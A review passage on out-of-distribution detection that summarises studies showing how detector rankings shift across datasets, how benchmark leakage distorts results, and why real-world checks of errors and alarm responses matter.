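In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical objection, mainly to OOD detectors built on classifiers that learn to tell several normal classes apart. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that neither method measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

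In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested with dogs as the out-of-distribution (OOD) class. A detector based on feature distance had a ROC-AUC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training did not require the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave both similar features. Detectors based on uncertainty fail for a different reason. Many ImageNet images show several objects, which makes a classifier's predictions uncertain even though the images are normal. These detectors had a ROC-AUC of only about 0.6 when separating such images from OOD ones.

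Li and colleagues also tested how much better feature distance would work if the builder knew which features mattered. Keeping only the most useful directions for a given OOD dataset raised ROC-AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with one OOD dataset made others harder to detect. Labelled outliers similarly made Deep SAD better at finding types close to the known one and worse at finding some others.

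Training on outliers does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier in the usual way and another to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outlier images, a method called outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also cut the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the classes it had learned. The classifier should have handled these images, so the training made it less reliable.

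Adding an "anything else" class helped with a narrower range of outliers. A classifier trained with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers correctly classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice.

Their criticism also applies to detectors that estimate the density of normal data, as many outlier detectors do. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the normal data gives a ROC-AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives 0.92 because it ranks higher values as more likely to be outliers. The best density model is therefore not always the best detector for a particular outlier type. The argument is weaker when the type is unknown, since on outliers centred on −2 the wrong model would have a ROC-AUC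 of only 0.08, while the correct one would still have 0.86.

### The case for imperfect detectors

An outlier detector can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as long as somebody checks that it works where they intend to use it. A smoke alarm, for example, measures particles in the air and still warns people of most fires. This argument is probably the best reply to Li and colleagues, and later studies support parts of it.

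In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on 17 sets of normal images, using models that link images and text. The detectors' ranking reversed repeatedly from one set to another. At a false positive rate of 5%, every detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one set. The researchers still consider the detectors valid and reject only the assumption that a ranking from one benchmark holds elsewhere.

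Held-out tests also explain many of the reversals in which detector does better. Some detectors use level, which is how strongly an image matches the closest class description. Others use sharpness, which is how far that match stands out from the rest. On photographs of birds, a detector that uses level missed 2% of OOD images, while one that does not use it missed 23%. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful. A builder who tests both on the intended data can choose the better one or combine them. Because the better choice depends on the data, a benchmark result is weaker evidence of how a detector will perform in a new setting. *TASTE* (2026) compared detectors under several kinds of shift and likewise found that none was consistently best.

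Some failures come from the test rather than the detector. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The test used memos as the OOD class, but the training data also contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as normal. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.911.

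Correcting the test did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe, though. In 19 settings without the leak, a simple classifier trained with OOD labels had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The data contained the information needed to find the outliers, but the detectors had no way to determine which part of it to use. A score of 0.911 may still be good enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the detector would score as well on an outlier type that depends on different information.

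### Unknowns that leave the inputs unchanged

Sometimes the input contains nothing that would help a detector identify an outlier. In *Beyond a Single Signal*, Ray (2026) tested 13 detectors on 12 kinds of "unknown unknown" in four datasets. On Adult, a collection of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, every detector was close to chance on all three kinds tested there, with ROC-AUCs from 0.49 to 0.53. The best detector reached 0.98 on a new type of object in a simulated grid world.

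Near-chance results on Adult follow from how Ray made the outliers. For two of the three kinds, Ray changed some of the income labels but left the inputs as they were. The detectors score only inputs, so they could not distinguish these records from normal ones. For the third kind, Ray added one to the education variable for a random 20% of people and changed some of their labels. Even a detector that picked out every altered record would have had a ROC-AUC of about 0.6, because the other 80% of the "outliers" were ordinary records (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The results are therefore poor evidence about the quality of the detectors, but better evidence that a model's predictions can become wrong while its inputs still look normal, here because the link between a person's circumstances and income has changed.

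### Detection, correct outputs and safe responses

People usually install an outlier detector to protect another system, such as a program that sorts nuts or a model that reads medical scans. A test on held-out outlier types measures only whether the detector flags the outliers. It does not measure whether the protected system gives the right output for those inputs, or whether somebody responds safely to the alarm.

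A system can be right about an outlier. A program that measures the width of nuts will probably measure a discoloured one correctly, and a hospital would rather have a model that can handle scans from a new machine than one that rejects them all. A system can also be wrong about a normal input, as with the Adult records. Suppose it gets 2% of 9,900 normal inputs wrong and 60% of 100 outliers wrong, for a total of 198 + 60 = 258 errors. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 56 of these errors, or 22%, if it flags the inputs the system gets wrong at the same rate as other inputs of the same kind. To find out how much the detector reduces the system's errors, an evaluator has to count them with and without the detector, for each outlier type.

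An alarm also has to lead to the right action. If the detector flags 90% of bent nuts, inspectors look at 80% of the flagged nuts, and they reject 90% of the bent ones they look at, the factory stops only about 65% of bent nuts. Inspectors may do worse on a new defect than on familiar ones, because they don't know what to look for and may dismiss the alarm as false. In other settings, the action itself can be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever it sees something unfamiliar may cause an accident.

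Raising the threshold in response to a rise in alarms can hide a new defect. Suppose the share of flagged nuts doubles from 1% to 2%. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the good nuts have changed slightly, for example because of a new supplier, but not if a new defect has appeared. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the two situations can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Any automatic rule that works without labels would then set the same threshold in both.

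Somebody therefore has to inspect nuts, including some that the detector passed. If a random sample of 300 unflagged nuts contains no defects, the factory can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of unflagged nuts are defective. Unlike a held-out-type test, this check covers every defect in current production that a careful inspector would recognise, including types nobody has named. The result holds only for current production, so the factory has to repeat the check as its tools wear and its suppliers change.
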